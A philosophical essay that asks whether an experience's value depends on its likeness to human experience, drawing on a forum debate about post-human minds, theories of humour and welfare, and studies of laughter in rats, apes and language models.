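# Does the value of an experience depend on its likeness to human experience?

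## What is being asked when we ask whether humour matters only to minds like ours?

One question in value theory, the study of what is good and why, is whether the worth of an experience depends on how closely it resembles human experience. People value humour, love and music. Other animals may have little or nothing like these, and a very different kind of mind might lack all three while having experiences no human has had. If likeness to human experience matters in itself, a world full of such minds could contain a great deal of pleasure and still be worth little. Otherwise, people who dismiss unfamiliar experiences may be overlooking much that is good and much that is terrible.

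A short version of the dispute took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with limited resources. In *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a user writing as Lila discussed "post-humans", which are biological, computational or hybrid beings that may dominate the future. Some on the forum hoped for a universe full of happy post-humans, and others feared one full of suffering. Lila raised the possibility that post-humans' lives might have neither positive nor negative value.

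The argument starts from the difficulty of knowing what a post-human very unlike us experiences. We could not trust its reports about its inner life, and it might have no brain chemistry that we recognise. We could instead look at its reward function, the rule that fixes which outcomes count as success for it. But a "paperclipper", an imagined machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, also has a reward function, and few people think that a universe of paperclips would be good. Lila then gave a simpler example, an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain", and nobody cares which way it points. Lila proposed building morality on human experience and valuing the experiences of animals and other entities "insofar as they are similar to human experience".

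The switch is a problem for anyone who equates happiness with a satisfied reward function. It gives less support to the remedy, because the switch's obvious flaw is that it feels nothing. Another commenter in the thread made roughly this point, saying that a reward system is probably necessary for sentience but not sufficient, and that pain is bad no matter who has it. Lila agreed with the first half.

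The longest reply, from a commenter, made what we can call the missing-sense argument. If our species lacked humour, or friendship, or the enjoyment of food, and someone then invented it, many of us would wrongly see no value in it. The commenter also described aliens who enjoy friendship and sex as we do but know nothing of music, jokes, learning or a good meal. Judging by their own case, they see no value in most of what people live for. They also know the pain of blows and cuts but not of burning or drowning, so they see no reason to save anyone from either.

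Lila was not persuaded and answered, "I don't think humor is inherently valuable." In Lila's view, humour happens to be valuable to humans, and a world in which it were not would be acceptable. The aliens would disagree with Lila's values, but nobody could show them to be objectively wrong. Lila allowed that some experiences might be better than ours, but only in degree, as a purer heroin would be.

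The commenter came back with a more careful position. If some beings do not laugh at jokes but have other good experiences instead, whether this is a problem depends on the quality and quantity of those other experiences. The commenter claimed confidence in very little: that some experiences are better for existing and others worse, and that we can rank some collections of them. A pinprick is preferable to being burned alive, and one burning is preferable to a thousand identical burnings. (Neither ranking tells us how many pinpricks, if any, would be as bad as one burning.)

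### Three claims about likeness

"The value of an experience depends on its likeness to ours" can mean at least three things, and the exchange shifts between them without notice.

The question can be whether likeness to us is evidence of what another mind experiences. We know how pain feels from our own case and infer it in others who resemble us. The commenter's example was a rat receiving rewarding brain stimulation. We have never had a rat's brain, but the chemistry corresponds to that of a happy human brain, and the rat acts as if it wants more, so we may conclude that it is probably enjoying itself. The likeness supports this inference but adds nothing to the rat's pleasure. The commenter therefore called likeness a useful heuristic, and even allowed that, if our understanding of consciousness never improves, it might be best to fill much of the universe with minds that resemble human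 ones. So a person could accept much of Lila's practical caution and reject her reason for it.

A much stronger claim, the similarity view, is that an experience is valuable only because, and to the degree that, it resembles human experience. If we knew for certain that a creature's experience felt glorious to it, though it was like nothing human, anyone who used likeness as evidence would no longer need it, but a defender of the similarity view would still consider the experience less valuable. Lila's "insofar as" reads most naturally as the similarity view, yet the worry that leads up to it, about how we could ever tell whether a post-human is happy, supports only the claim about evidence.

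The remark that humour is valuable "to humans" treats value as relative to whoever does the valuing. It draws on Lila's moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what anyone cares about. But anti-realism leaves open which experiences we should care about, so it does not favour human-like ones. If it is true, a person who cares about the joys of very strange minds is no more mistaken than a person who does not. The commenter recognised that if nobody can be right about moral questions, that damages the reply no more than it damages the original post. The commenter also asked about aliens who feel nothing like what a tortured human feels and therefore see nothing bad in torture. An anti-realist can grant that no fact would refute these aliens and still oppose them with full conviction.

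Lila also tried out, with stated low confidence, the idea that "conscious" might just mean "similar to one's own mind". An unfamiliar mind would then be less conscious, and so have less experience for anyone to value. Lila noticed that an American who accepted this definition would have to regard someone in sub-Saharan Africa as less conscious than a fellow American, and was very reluctant to accept that conclusion. More generally, because human beings differ from one another, anyone who makes value depend on likeness has to specify likeness to whom, and in what respect.

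### Intrinsic value and valence

When Lila denied that humour is "inherently" valuable, the word could have had two meanings. One is intrinsic value, the value a thing has for its own sake. Instrumental value, by contrast, is the value a thing has as a means to something else. Wealth is the standard example of a merely instrumental good, as in the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025).

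The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. The chain of answers eventually reaches something that "just is" good, and that thing has intrinsic value. The same chain works for a joke told at a tense dinner. The joke was good because it relaxed the guests, and relaxed guests enjoy themselves. If the chain stops at enjoyment, humour is a means, and any other source of equal enjoyment could replace it without loss. If being amused is good in its own right, the chain stops sooner. William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, one of the longest, includes knowledge, beauty, friendship, adventure and novelty. It doesn't name humour, though humour could come under "pleasures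 and satisfactions" or aesthetic experience.

So a person can deny that humour has intrinsic value and still think laughter is worth a great deal. Denying that humour has intrinsic value is also different from thinking its value is relative to humans, which Lila also seems to have meant.

The notion of intrinsic value is also a problem for the similarity view. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who did most to shape the modern notion, proposed testing for it by imagining that a thing exists alone and asking whether its existence would be good. He later held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself. Likeness to human experience is a relation to something else. Whether an alien's delight resembles human delight depends on what humans happen to be like, and on Moore's conception that cannot alter the delight's intrinsic value. A defender might answer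 that "like human experience" is shorthand for certain features, such as warmth or amusement, that an experience can have by itself. But then those features give the experience its value, and it is no longer clear why it matters that humans have them.

One candidate for such a feature is valence, which is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. Happiness and elation have positive valence, while fear and toothache have negative valence. Looking at a pen on a desk, an example from Luca Barlassina's *Valence*, usually has none. Philosophers disagree about whether pleasant experiences have one feeling in common. Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, argued that quenching a fierce thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy share no distinctive quality, and that they are all pleasures because we want them while we have them. On the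 other side, Barlassina cites evidence that a single brain network underlies the pleasantness of things as different as sex and money, and that paracetamol changes the unpleasantness of both social and physical pain. Peter Carruthers, in *On Valence*, reports a growing view that valence is the common currency of intuitive decisions in humans and other animals.

If that view is right, an experience could be pleasant, as ours can be, and still be foreign to us in every other way. Someone who thinks only likeness in valence matters would then have no reason to discount it. But the evidence comes from animals with brains, so it doesn't by itself show that valence would be the same thing in a mind built very differently.

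### What is good about hearing a joke?

Valence belongs to single experiences, while welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three families that philosophers still use. Hedonism is the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience. Desire theory is the view that welfare consists in getting what one wants, or would want on reflection. Objective-list theory is the view that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a being whether or not it wants or enjoys them.

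A joke that Barlassina retells illustrates the differences. Two behaviourists, who hold that being pleased is just behaving in a pleased way, have just made love. One says to the other, "I know you liked it. Did I like it?" A tired commuter overhears this on a train and laughs. What good has the joke done her?

A hedonist would say that the commuter's amusement was good for her only because it was pleasant. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, so an equally strong and lasting pleasure from a hot bath would have done her as much good. John Stuart Mill also counted quality, which lets the pleasure of wit outrank a bodily one, although critics have long objected that a hedonist who counts anything beyond pleasantness is no longer a hedonist. On either view, the joke did her no good if she laughed out of politeness and felt nothing.

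A desire theorist asks whether a joke gave its listener something she wanted. She may not have been wishing for a joke, but once amused she may want the amusement to go on, and on one version of the theory the strength of that preference measures the benefit. If she would rather have had quiet and her book, that would have been better for her, however good the joke. Parfit imagines choosing between a party, where he would enjoy eating, dancing and laughing with friends, and an evening at home with *King Lear*. Knowing what both would be like, he prefers the tragedy, so on this theory the evening at home is better for him even though he would laugh less.

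Desire theory and hedonism differ more sharply over the person telling the joke. She wants her friends to find it funny, but they laugh out of pity, and she never finds out. Her evening feels just as it would have if the laughter had been real, so a hedonist would say she has lost nothing. On the version of desire theory that Parfit calls the Success Theory, which counts all of a person's desires about her own life, she is worse off without knowing it.

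An objective-list theorist has to decide whether humour belongs on the list. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity and the awareness of true beauty, but not humour. One could add it, or argue that getting a joke is a small exercise of understanding, since the commuter has to see why a behaviourist would need to ask somebody else. Parfit also lists sadistic pleasure among the bad things, so a cruel joke might harm the person who enjoys it, whereas a hedonist would count the pleasure as a benefit. Critics find it high-handed to declare things good for people who neither want nor enjoy them, so some theorists hold that an item on the list benefits someone only if she also enjoys or wants it.

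None of these answers refers to likeness to human experience. Perfectionism, a relative of objective-list theory, comes closest, since it holds that things are good for us because they perfect human nature. A perfectionist could say that humour is good for humans for that reason, and that a being with another nature has other goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, most philosophers assume that the same theory of welfare applies to humans, non-human animals and perhaps AI, while a minority would use different theories for humans and non-humans. Even the minority position differs from the similarity view, because different things can make different lives go well without the unfamiliar lives mattering less.

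### Good for someone, and good

The two sentences of Lila's reply also concern different kinds of value. The first, that humour is valuable to humans, can naturally be read as a claim about what is good for them, their welfare. The second, that a world without humour would be acceptable, is about how good the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* calls this second kind of goodness "goodness simpliciter", meaning good without any "for". Something can be good for someone without being good simpliciter. A villain's health is good for the villain, but we may still think it bad that he is so well.

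Moore thought the phrase "good for me" was confused. He argued that when I call pleasure my own good, I can mean only that the pleasure is good or that my having it is good. One objection starts with a world that contains nothing but a beautiful Vermeer. If that world has value, the value is not good for anybody. A world that contains one person with a happy life seems different, because everything of value in it is good for her, and an account that uses only "good" leaves this out. Abma's *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter* surveys the debate over whether all non-instrumental value is of one of these kinds or whether both kinds exist.

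The choice affects how we judge a world without humour. Welfarists, who hold that welfare is the only value, will find nothing to regret in such a world if its inhabitants have enough other goods. Someone who thinks wit has a value of its own, as the Vermeer might, can agree that no inhabitant is worse off and still think the world is worse without wit. The commenter's answer about quality and quantity fits the welfarist view better, and it assumes we can compare the substitute experiences with the ones they replace.

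We first need to settle what humour is and whether another kind of mind could have it. We can then consider the case for and against the similarity view, and what a mind or a world loses by lacking a human good. The next problem is how to tell whether an unfamiliar experience is good or bad, and how to put it on one scale with ours. The last questions are whether enough small goods or harms can outweigh a great one, and whether good experiences can make up for bad ones.

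## What is humour, and could other kinds of mind have it?

Amusement is a pleasant state of mind directed at something, such as a pun, a clumsy cat or our own mistake. Psychologists call the feeling mirth. It often comes with laughter, but people also laugh from embarrassment or when tickled. A person can also recognise a joke, and even explain how it works, without enjoying it. These distinctions matter when we ask about other minds, because laughter and the ability to spot a joke are much easier to observe than amusement.

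Funniness depends on the listener too. The course notes *The Hurley Model of Humor* compare it to the colour red, which depends partly on who is looking. The joke about a man who walks into a bar and says "ouch" works only on someone who expected a bar that serves drinks.

### The main theories

For about two thousand years, most philosophers who wrote about laughter thought it expressed scorn. Thomas Hobbes called it "sudden glory", the pleasure of suddenly seeing that we are better than somebody else. Francis Hutcheson replied in the 18th century that a gentleman who sees ragged beggars from his coach will feel better off than they are, but is more likely to weep than to laugh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* also cites an experiment by Lambert Deckers, who asked people to lift a series of weights that looked identical. The first several weighed the same,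 but the next was much heavier or lighter. Most people laughed, though they had nobody to feel superior to.

Relief theorists such as Herbert Spencer and Sigmund Freud thought that laughter releases nervous energy the mind has built up and no longer needs. Freud believed that jokes about sex and aggression free the energy we normally spend repressing sexual and aggressive feelings. If so, people who repress these feelings should laugh hardest, but Hans Eysenck found that people who express them openly enjoy the jokes most. Hardly any scholars now defend relief as a general explanation of humour.

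According to the incongruity theory, the leading view today, amusement is a response to something that violates our expectations or our usual ways of classifying things. But a violated expectation isn't always amusing. *Inside “Inside Jokes”* (Greengross and Mankoff, 2012) gives the example of coming home to find your house burned to ashes. The philosopher Michael Clark added the condition that the person enjoys the incongruity, at least partly for its own sake. Even this may not be sufficient, because an audience that knows Oedipus killed the king can enjoy hearing him swear to punish the killer without finding it funny.

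Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren (2010), in *Benign Violations*, proposed that people laugh when something seems wrong or threatening and, at the same time, all right. We laugh when a friend tickles us because it is a mock attack from someone we trust, but the same touch from a menacing stranger is only a threat. The theory explains the burned house well. It explains puns less well, because the only thing wrong in a pun is a small liberty with language, and a definition of "violation" broad enough to include that would include almost anything.

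Tickling is also central to the play theory. Chimpanzees and gorillas wrestle and chase with a relaxed, open mouth and a panting sound, which lets a partner know that a bite is only pretend. Jan van Hooff argued that human laughter evolved from this display. Humour would then be a later kind of play that uses ideas and conversation instead of wrestling and chasing. We say things we don't believe, or lead a listener towards the wrong meaning, in a setting where nobody will be harmed. Morreall's *Humor as Cognitive Play* defines humour as play with cognitive shifts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these theories may not be rivals, since each may describe a different aspect of humour.

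### Mirth as a reward for finding mistakes

Incongruity theorists can describe what we laugh at without explaining why amusement feels good. Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams made this the central question of *Inside Jokes* (2011). Their answer starts with how people think under time pressure. We can't work out everything that might happen next, so we guess, and most of our guesses are good enough. The guesses go into what the authors call a mental space, a region of working memory where we build our picture of a situation. Many enter without our noticing, and some are false.

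We can hardly miss an open contradiction. In an example from the Washington Examiner's *Hee Hee=MC2*, someone plans to hold a meeting in Fred's office, thinking that he is away, and arrives to find him at his desk. A hidden mistake takes effort to find, and the brain has other uses for that effort. Natural selection can still lead a brain to check its assumptions by making the checking pleasant. The book compares mirth to candy in a parable that *Hurley-Dennett-Adams* (2012), a review of the book, quotes in full. A mother whose children won't clean their rooms hides candy under the toys and laundry, and by noon the children have tidied everything while hunting for it.

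Dennett's formal version has five conditions: a belief is active in a mental space, it got there covertly, the thinker takes it to be true, the thinker then finds that it is false, and the discovery brings no strong negative emotion.

A joke from Tufts Now's *Everyone’s a Comedian* (2012) meets all five. Herman, an elderly man, is driving on the highway when his wife phones to warn him that a madman is driving the wrong way on Route 280. "Not just one," says Herman, "there are hundreds!"

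As we listen, we picture Herman driving in the right direction, in danger from somebody else. This belief is active, because we use it to make sense of his wife's worry, and covert, because nobody has told us which way Herman is driving and we haven't thought to ask. We take it as settled until he mentions the hundreds of other cars, and then we have to explain why they are all coming straight at him if he is going the right way. The easiest solution is to give up our assumption and conclude that Herman is the madman. The discovery is pleasant because nobody has come to harm yet, and we wouldn't laugh if we made it from his passenger seat.

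Herman has made a mistake of his own, which he hasn't noticed. Hurley, Dennett and Adams think that humour began with people's pleasure at discovering their own errors, such as hunting for sunglasses that are on top of their heads. It extended to other people's errors because humans can think about what others believe. Comedians later learned to supply far stronger doses of this pleasure than daily life does, which Dennett compares to chocolate cake for a sweet tooth. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, reviewing their book in *Why we laugh* (2011), says they explain laughing aloud as a public signal that we can clean up our own minds, which attracts friends and mates.

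Greengross and Mankoff agree the theory works very well for jokes with a set-up and a punchline, but they doubt it works for much else. People laugh again at a *Seinfeld* episode they know well, though it can no longer mislead them. "Nice weather", said in the rain, creates no false belief. Correcting a false assumption also isn't always funny. A crossword solver who takes the clue "Pop star" to mean a singer, and then sees that the answer is "nova", has an "aha" experience but doesn't laugh. Most people who hear that a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, assume the ball costs ten cents, and they aren't amused to learn that it costs five.

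These last cases are the strongest objections, because all five conditions seem to hold and yet no mirth follows. Finding a hidden mistake may be part of many jokes, but something else must make them funny. The evolutionary story is also incomplete, because the mistakes that matter most for survival are seldom funny, and finding lost keys in one's own pocket, which is supposed to be the original form of humour, often isn't funny either.

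### Would any intelligent mind need a sense of humour?

Hurley, Dennett and Adams think other kinds of mind could have humour. According to Mapping Ignorance's *What are you laughing at?*, they reason that any intelligent being would have to check its tacit assumptions and would have evolved some emotion to help it do so. Any mind that has to guess quickly from limited information plausibly does need such checks, but it is harder to accept that the emotion must be pleasant. In their account, pleasure motivates a brain to check its assumptions when it has other things to do. Another mind might check automatically, as our bodies regulate their temperature, or might feel uneasy until it had found the mistake.

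If another species did have such an emotion, it need not feel like ours. Hunger and thirst feel different so that we know whether to look for food or water. On this theory, mirth also only has to differ from a mind's other feelings and occur at the right times. So even those who expect humour in every intelligent species leave room for a version whose feeling no human would recognise.

The other theories tie humour more closely to our own history. If humour comes from a sense of superiority, we should expect it in rivals who compare themselves with one another, but not in a mind that lives alone or doesn't care about rank. The relief theory requires nerves that build up pressure, and human nerves don't seem to do that. Any mind that forms expectations will sometimes meet an incongruity, but it could respond with curiosity or alarm and never with enjoyment. The benign violation theory requires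 a mind that can see a threat and also see that it is safe. On the play theory, humour depended on mammals practising fighting with each other, apes panting while they did it, and one line of apes learning to talk. If that theory is right, a species whose young never play-fight could be as clever as we are and have nothing like humour.

### Laughter, play and teasing in other animals

If humour grew out of play, other animals might have the beginnings of it. But laughter is weak evidence of humour even in humans. When Robert Provine studied people talking in public places, only 10 to 20 per cent of the remarks just before a laugh were even remotely humorous. A typical remark was "I'll see you guys later!" He also estimated that people laugh thirty times more often in company than alone. *A Theory of Laughter* explains this by proposing that an animal laughs when its brain registers some sign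 of danger, stronger signs of safety, and company. On this account, the same rule would apply to rats.

When young rats play-fight, they chirp at about 50 kHz, too high for humans to hear. In the late 1990s Jaak Panksepp and Jeffrey Burgdorf proposed that these chirps were a kind of laughter, and they tested the idea by tickling rats by hand. The rats chirped more when tickled than when stroked, and they sought out the hand that had tickled them. In *Neural Correlates of Ticklishness in the Rat Somatosensory Cortex* (2016), Shimpei Ishiyama and Michael Brecht tickled rats on a raised platform under bright light, which makes rats anxious, and the rats chirped far less. This fits the play theory well, since play depends on feeling safe. It is also some evidence that rats enjoy being tickled, though they can do so without noticing anything incongruous.

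Davila Ross, Owren and Zimmermann (2009), in *Reconstructing the Evolution of Laughter in Great Apes and Humans*, compared the sounds that more than 20 young apes and three human infants made while being tickled. The family tree they built from the acoustic features of these sounds matched the one geneticists had already established. The most likely explanation is that humans and the other great apes inherited laughter from a common ancestor that lived at least 10 million years ago. Gorillas and bonobos could extend a laughing breath to three or four times its normal length, a degree of control that many researchers had thought was unique to humans. The infants, like the apes, were laughing at touch, so the study can't show when anyone began to laugh at an idea.

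Teasing comes closer to humour, because the teaser has to anticipate what the other will expect. *Spontaneous Playful Teasing in Four Great Ape Species* (Laumer, Winkler and colleagues, 2024) reports 142 clear cases of teasing, of 18 types, in 75 hours of video of orangutans, chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas in zoos. An ape would poke another and pull back, dangle something in front of its face, or offer an object and then withdraw it. The teaser typically watched the other's face for a response, and repeated or varied the trick if none came. Most cases happened when the animals were relaxed, and the teasers seldom made the usual play face. So great apes can set out to violate one another's expectations for fun, or at least for a reaction. The videos can't show whether the teaser enjoys the violated expectation itself, as Clark's definition of amusement requires, or only the attention.

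Winkler, Laumer and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos Tend to Behave Optimistically After Hearing Laughter*, trained a handful of bonobos to approach black boxes, which contained food, and to pass over white ones, which were empty. They then offered grey boxes. The bonobos were more likely to approach a grey box after a recording of bonobo laughter than after a control sound, as if they had become more hopeful. The result needs repeating because the study used so few animals. If it holds up, hearing laughter can lift a bonobo's mood, but the experiment did not test whether bonobos find anything funny.

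Koko, a gorilla who learned signs from her human carers, is the only ape with a reputation for telling jokes. She reportedly laughed at her own jokes and at other people's. In *Laughing with machines*, Hietalahti (2021) treats this as circumstantial evidence that some animals have some sense of humour, which seems fair given that it comes from a single animal whose signs other people had to interpret. Dennett said in 2012 that he thought chimpanzees and bonobos have fun, but that it looks very different from humour. The later work on teasing narrows that difference but does not remove it.

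Machines present the opposite difficulty, since they can handle jokes without any sign of play or pleasure. Hietalahti distinguishes producing and recognising jokes, which machines could already do to some degree when he wrote, from having a sense of humour, which includes being amused. He thinks a humanlike sense of humour would also require a worldview, self-consciousness, the capacity for self-reflection and self-criticism, and some way of losing control, as people do when they laugh. Language models have become far more capable since then, but their understanding of jokes can still be shallow. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2025) replaced the word that made each pun work. When a sentence called a comedian's life "chaotic" instead of "a joke", models still tended to report a pun, and their accuracy could drop to about 20 per cent on unfamiliar wordplay. Newer models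 may well do better, but even a perfect score would show only that a system can tell puns from other sentences. This kind of test doesn't measure valence, so it can't show whether a system feels amusement, which has positive valence.

### What is there to value in humour?

The most obvious good in humour is pleasure, and a mind without jokes could get plenty of pleasure from other things, as a tickled rat may already do. A hedonist would consider that pleasure enough.

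Insight is a less obvious benefit, and philosophers disagree about it. Immanuel Kant thought that reason gains nothing from a joke and that our enjoyment comes from the shaking of our insides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that humour can help us see ourselves more objectively. Someone who spills ketchup on his shirt at a dinner party can think only about the shirt, or he can laugh and see himself as one of millions of people who have embarrassed themselves at dinner. Another mind could reach that view without laughing, and could find its false assumptions as the crossword solver does, but it might lack the human ability to enjoy having been wrong.

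Provine's results suggest that much of what people get from laughter is company, whether or not anyone has said something witty. Animals also get company from play, grooming and touch, so a species that never joked could still have close friendships. Unlike tickling, a joke lets two people who laugh at it find out that they think alike, because it works only on a listener who makes the expected assumption. Beings who knew each other's assumptions directly would not need to find this out.

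Humour also relieves distress. When people treat a stressful situation playfully, their heart rate, blood pressure and stress hormones fall, and laughter raises their tolerance of pain. People have joked even when they were about to die, as Thomas More did when he asked for help climbing the scaffold for his execution and added that he could get down by himself. A mind that did not fear death would not need that comfort, and one that did might have another, such as an ability to calm itself at will. But a mind as easily distressed as ours, with neither humour nor a substitute, would suffer more than we do.

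A mind without humour could therefore still find pleasure, insight, company and relief. It could not enjoy an incongruity for its own sake, because that enjoyment is close to what amusement is. If humour itself has intrinsic value, the value must lie in that enjoyment.

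## Must an experience resemble ours to have value?

A mind without amusement might have an enjoyment that no human has felt. On the similarity view, that enjoyment is worth less than amusement only because it is unlike human experience. There is a serious case for this view, though it can sound like prejudice when stated this bluntly.

### The case for likeness

The similarity view avoids some absurd conclusions. If a being's welfare were the satisfaction of its reward function, a machine that turned a planet into paperclips would have a very good life, and an electrical switch would be well off whenever somebody flicked it to the position labelled "pleasure". We should even mass-produce switches, since satisfying them takes far fewer resources than satisfying people. Hardly anyone believes this, and the similarity view gives a simple reason to reject it, since a switch has almost nothing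 in common with a happy person.

The view also fits the way many people rank minds. In *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, Lila describes the common intuitions that humans are certainly conscious, that animals are less conscious the less they resemble us, that plants aren't conscious, and that computers are conscious only if they behave like human thought processes. Definitions that start from a general property, such as complexity or integration, tend to count things as conscious that few people would. Some people have speculated, for example, that corporations may be conscious. Lila prefers to start with the intuitions instead of stretching definitions to fit them.

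A defender can also argue that we learned the word "pleasure" only from human cases, such as warm baths and good news, so an alien state that has nothing in common with those cases isn't a pleasure. This is probably the best argument for the view, and it does show that some likeness is necessary. But the alien state only has to share whatever makes the human cases pleasures. A warm bath and good news have little in common except that both are pleasant, and we don't value either less for being unlike the other.

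Lila also had a more personal reason for caring about likeness, based on the view that remaining the same person is a matter of degree. Your self of five minutes ago is more "you" than your self of five years ago, who is more "you" than Mike, a middle-aged Republican farmer in Iowa, and Mike is far more "you" than his chicken. Lila would regard turning into Mike, with no trace of the old self left, as almost as bad as death, "even though Mike is happy". It is reasonable to dread this, but wanting to keep your own mind as it is gives you no reason to value other minds less. Mike's happiness could be worth as much as Lila's even if Lila would lose nearly everything by becoming Mike.

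### Can a switch be happy?

We can reject the idea of a happy switch without appealing to likeness. A reward function is only a rule that someone could write down. The paperclip machine's rule gives a high score to a world with plenty of paperclips. The score would stay high even if the machine made them and then broke down for good, leaving nobody to enjoy it. The switch is an even clearer case, because swapping its two labels would turn its "pain" into "pleasure" without changing the wiring.

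The switch doesn't qualify because nothing feels good or bad to it. We can require that an experience feel good or bad to whoever has it, as one of Lila's critics in the thread did. The critic thought it was not absurd to value paperclip machines if they experience happiness and suffering, and asked whether such a machine has any experience that it strongly dislikes. If it does, the critic wants it not to suffer. This requirement excludes the switch but can include a very strange mind that feels something, whereas the similarity view discounts both.

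Our reaction to a universe full of paperclips is a poor guide here because it mixes the question of whether the paperclips are worth having with the question of whether anyone is happy. We can be glad that a man enjoys collecting beer mats without seeing any point in beer mats. If the machine has feelings, we can likewise want it to be happy without wanting more paperclips.

Lila replied that we could never settle by observation whether the machine feels pain. We can find out whether certain neurons fire, but Lila doubted that any experiment could show whether an experience lies behind the behaviour. This is a serious difficulty, and likeness to ourselves may be the best evidence we have. But if the machine is in pain, the pain is just as bad whether or not we can detect it.

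The machine is a harder case for some versions of desire theory. If wanting something just means being built to bring it about, then the machine wants paperclips and gets them, so its life goes very well. A desire theorist who finds this absurd can say that only the desires of beings with feelings matter, or that a desire must involve some felt attraction to its object. Either change would exclude the machine as long as it feels nothing, and neither refers to human beings.

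### What the view costs

If an experience matters more when the mind having it is more like ours, then some people's experiences matter more than others'. Lila saw that defining consciousness as similarity to one's own mind would lead to "some degree of moral egotism" and to ranking Americans above sub-Saharan Africans, which Lila was very reluctant to accept. But Lila thought the discount for less similar people would be negligible, because most humans are very similar to one another, and easier to accept than the idea that corporations are conscious. Lila added that ordinary morality already allows some selfishness and a strong preference for kin.

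The first of these is weaker than it looks, because even a small discount adds up across many people. If someone discounts the suffering of eight billion strangers by only one per cent, the total discount equals the suffering of eighty million people. The appeal to ordinary morality is no better. Ordinary morality permits a father to feed his own daughter before the neighbour's child. He may think he owes his daughter more, but he doesn't think the other child's hunger is a lesser evil, which is what the similarity view requires.

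The similarity view also discounts the experiences of our ancestors. Each generation closely resembled the one before, yet if we go back far enough we reach *Homo erectus*, then apes, then small furry animals that looked nothing like us. A defender of the view can draw a line somewhere, so that a mother's toothache has no value or disvalue and her daughter's does. This is hard to believe, since the two toothaches would have been almost identical. The defender can instead say that value fades gradually as the resemblance weakens.

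The idea that value fades as experiences become less like ours is coherent, since baldness and height also come in degrees. But if an ancestor's toothache hurt her exactly as much as yours hurts you, the similarity view implies that hers was less bad because she had no language, thought differently about the future and enjoyed different smells. If a defender replies that her toothache probably hurt less, then the intensity of the pain explains the fading, and likeness is only a rough sign of that intensity.

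One reader of Lila's post wondered whether *Homo erectus*, or even early farmers, would have found our values and projects worthwhile. We have drifted from their standard, as our distant descendants may from ours. Anyone who judges the value of an experience by its likeness to present-day human experience has to explain why experience at this stage of our lineage is the right standard.

### The missing-sense argument

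The case of the humourless species attacks the similarity view more directly. Written out as premises, it runs like this:

1. A species without humour that judged experiences by their likeness to its own would conclude that humour has no value.
2. That conclusion would be mistaken.
3. When we dismiss an experience for being unlike ours, we judge in the same way.
4. A way of judging that leads to such mistakes is not a reliable guide to which experiences have value.
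5. Therefore, the fact that an experience is unlike ours is not a good reason to conclude that it has no value.

Premise 1 is only about what such a species would conclude if it judged by likeness, and it seems secure. The commenter who proposed the argument began by predicting that many members of the species would see no value in humour, but the argument doesn't need that prediction, which may be wrong. People who get nothing out of music usually take their friends' word that it is wonderful, and a humourless visitor could notice how much time and money humans spend on comedy.

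Lila rejected premise 2, and whether that is reasonable depends on what the species has got wrong. Its members may think that laughing people feel nothing or are having some kind of fit. That is a factual mistake, and an anti-realist can say so too. But they may instead know exactly how delightful amusement is and remain indifferent, in which case they aren't missing any fact about the experience. A moral realist, who thinks that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitude to them, can still say that they have overlooked its value, while Lila can say that they merely disagree with us. The missing-sense argument can't settle this, because premise 2 already assumes that there is something for the species to be mistaken about.

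A defender of the similarity view could also deny premise 3, arguing that the aliens go wrong because they measure experiences against their own, when the correct measure is human experience. Since we use that measure, we don't make their mistake. This reply is consistent, but the aliens could argue the same for alien experience, and neither side could defend its measure without first assuming that its own experiences are the ones that count.

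The commenter loosely defines thinking as impartial if another mind with the same knowledge but in different circumstances would not reach contradictory conclusions. The commenter gives the example of two soldiers in the First World War who fail this test. One thinks it would be good if Germany won, the other thinks it would be bad, and each holds his opinion because of the country he comes from. Two species that each judge the value of an experience by its likeness to their own also fail the test.

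Lila thought that "impartial" was a contradiction in a discussion of values. She has a point, because the soldiers contradict each other only if each claims that his side's victory would be good, full stop. "I want Germany to win" and "I want Germany to lose" can both be true when different people say them. A defender of the similarity view could similarly retreat to saying "I care most about experiences like mine." This removes the contradiction but gives up the claim about which experiences have value. It also gives the aliens, and any human who cares about strange minds, no reason to change their opinion.

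Premise 4 needs care because a generally reliable method can sometimes fail. Imagine ten species, each with one great joy that the other nine lack. If all ten joys are good, each species that judges by likeness is right about its own joy and wrong about the other nine. If only the human joy is good, humans who judge by likeness are right about all ten, though only by luck. We can't say how often the method fails without first knowing which joys are good. But a human who uses it will dismiss the nine nonhuman joys in either case, so the dismissal isn't evidence that those joys are worthless.

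For the same reason, the argument doesn't show that any particular alien experience is good. A stopped clock that shows noon gives us no evidence about whether it is noon. The commenter found it plausible that some experiences are far more profound than anything humans have felt, or as intensely good as torture is bad. The missing-sense argument allows for such experiences, but also for alien experiences that are dull or horrible. To tell which kind an experience is, we would need evidence about the experience itself.

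### The same argument with torture

The commenter applies the same argument to suffering by asking about aliens who feel nothing like the pain of torture. If these aliens judge experiences by how closely they resemble their own, they will hear the screams and conclude that nothing bad is happening. Lila never answered the question in the thread.

The question is harder for pain than for humour. Lila could call a humourless world acceptable partly because we can imagine its inhabitants enjoying something else. No similar thought makes torture acceptable. Someone who says pain just happens to be bad for humans still has to decide what to think of aliens who torture humans, and few of us would see their behaviour as a harmless difference in taste.

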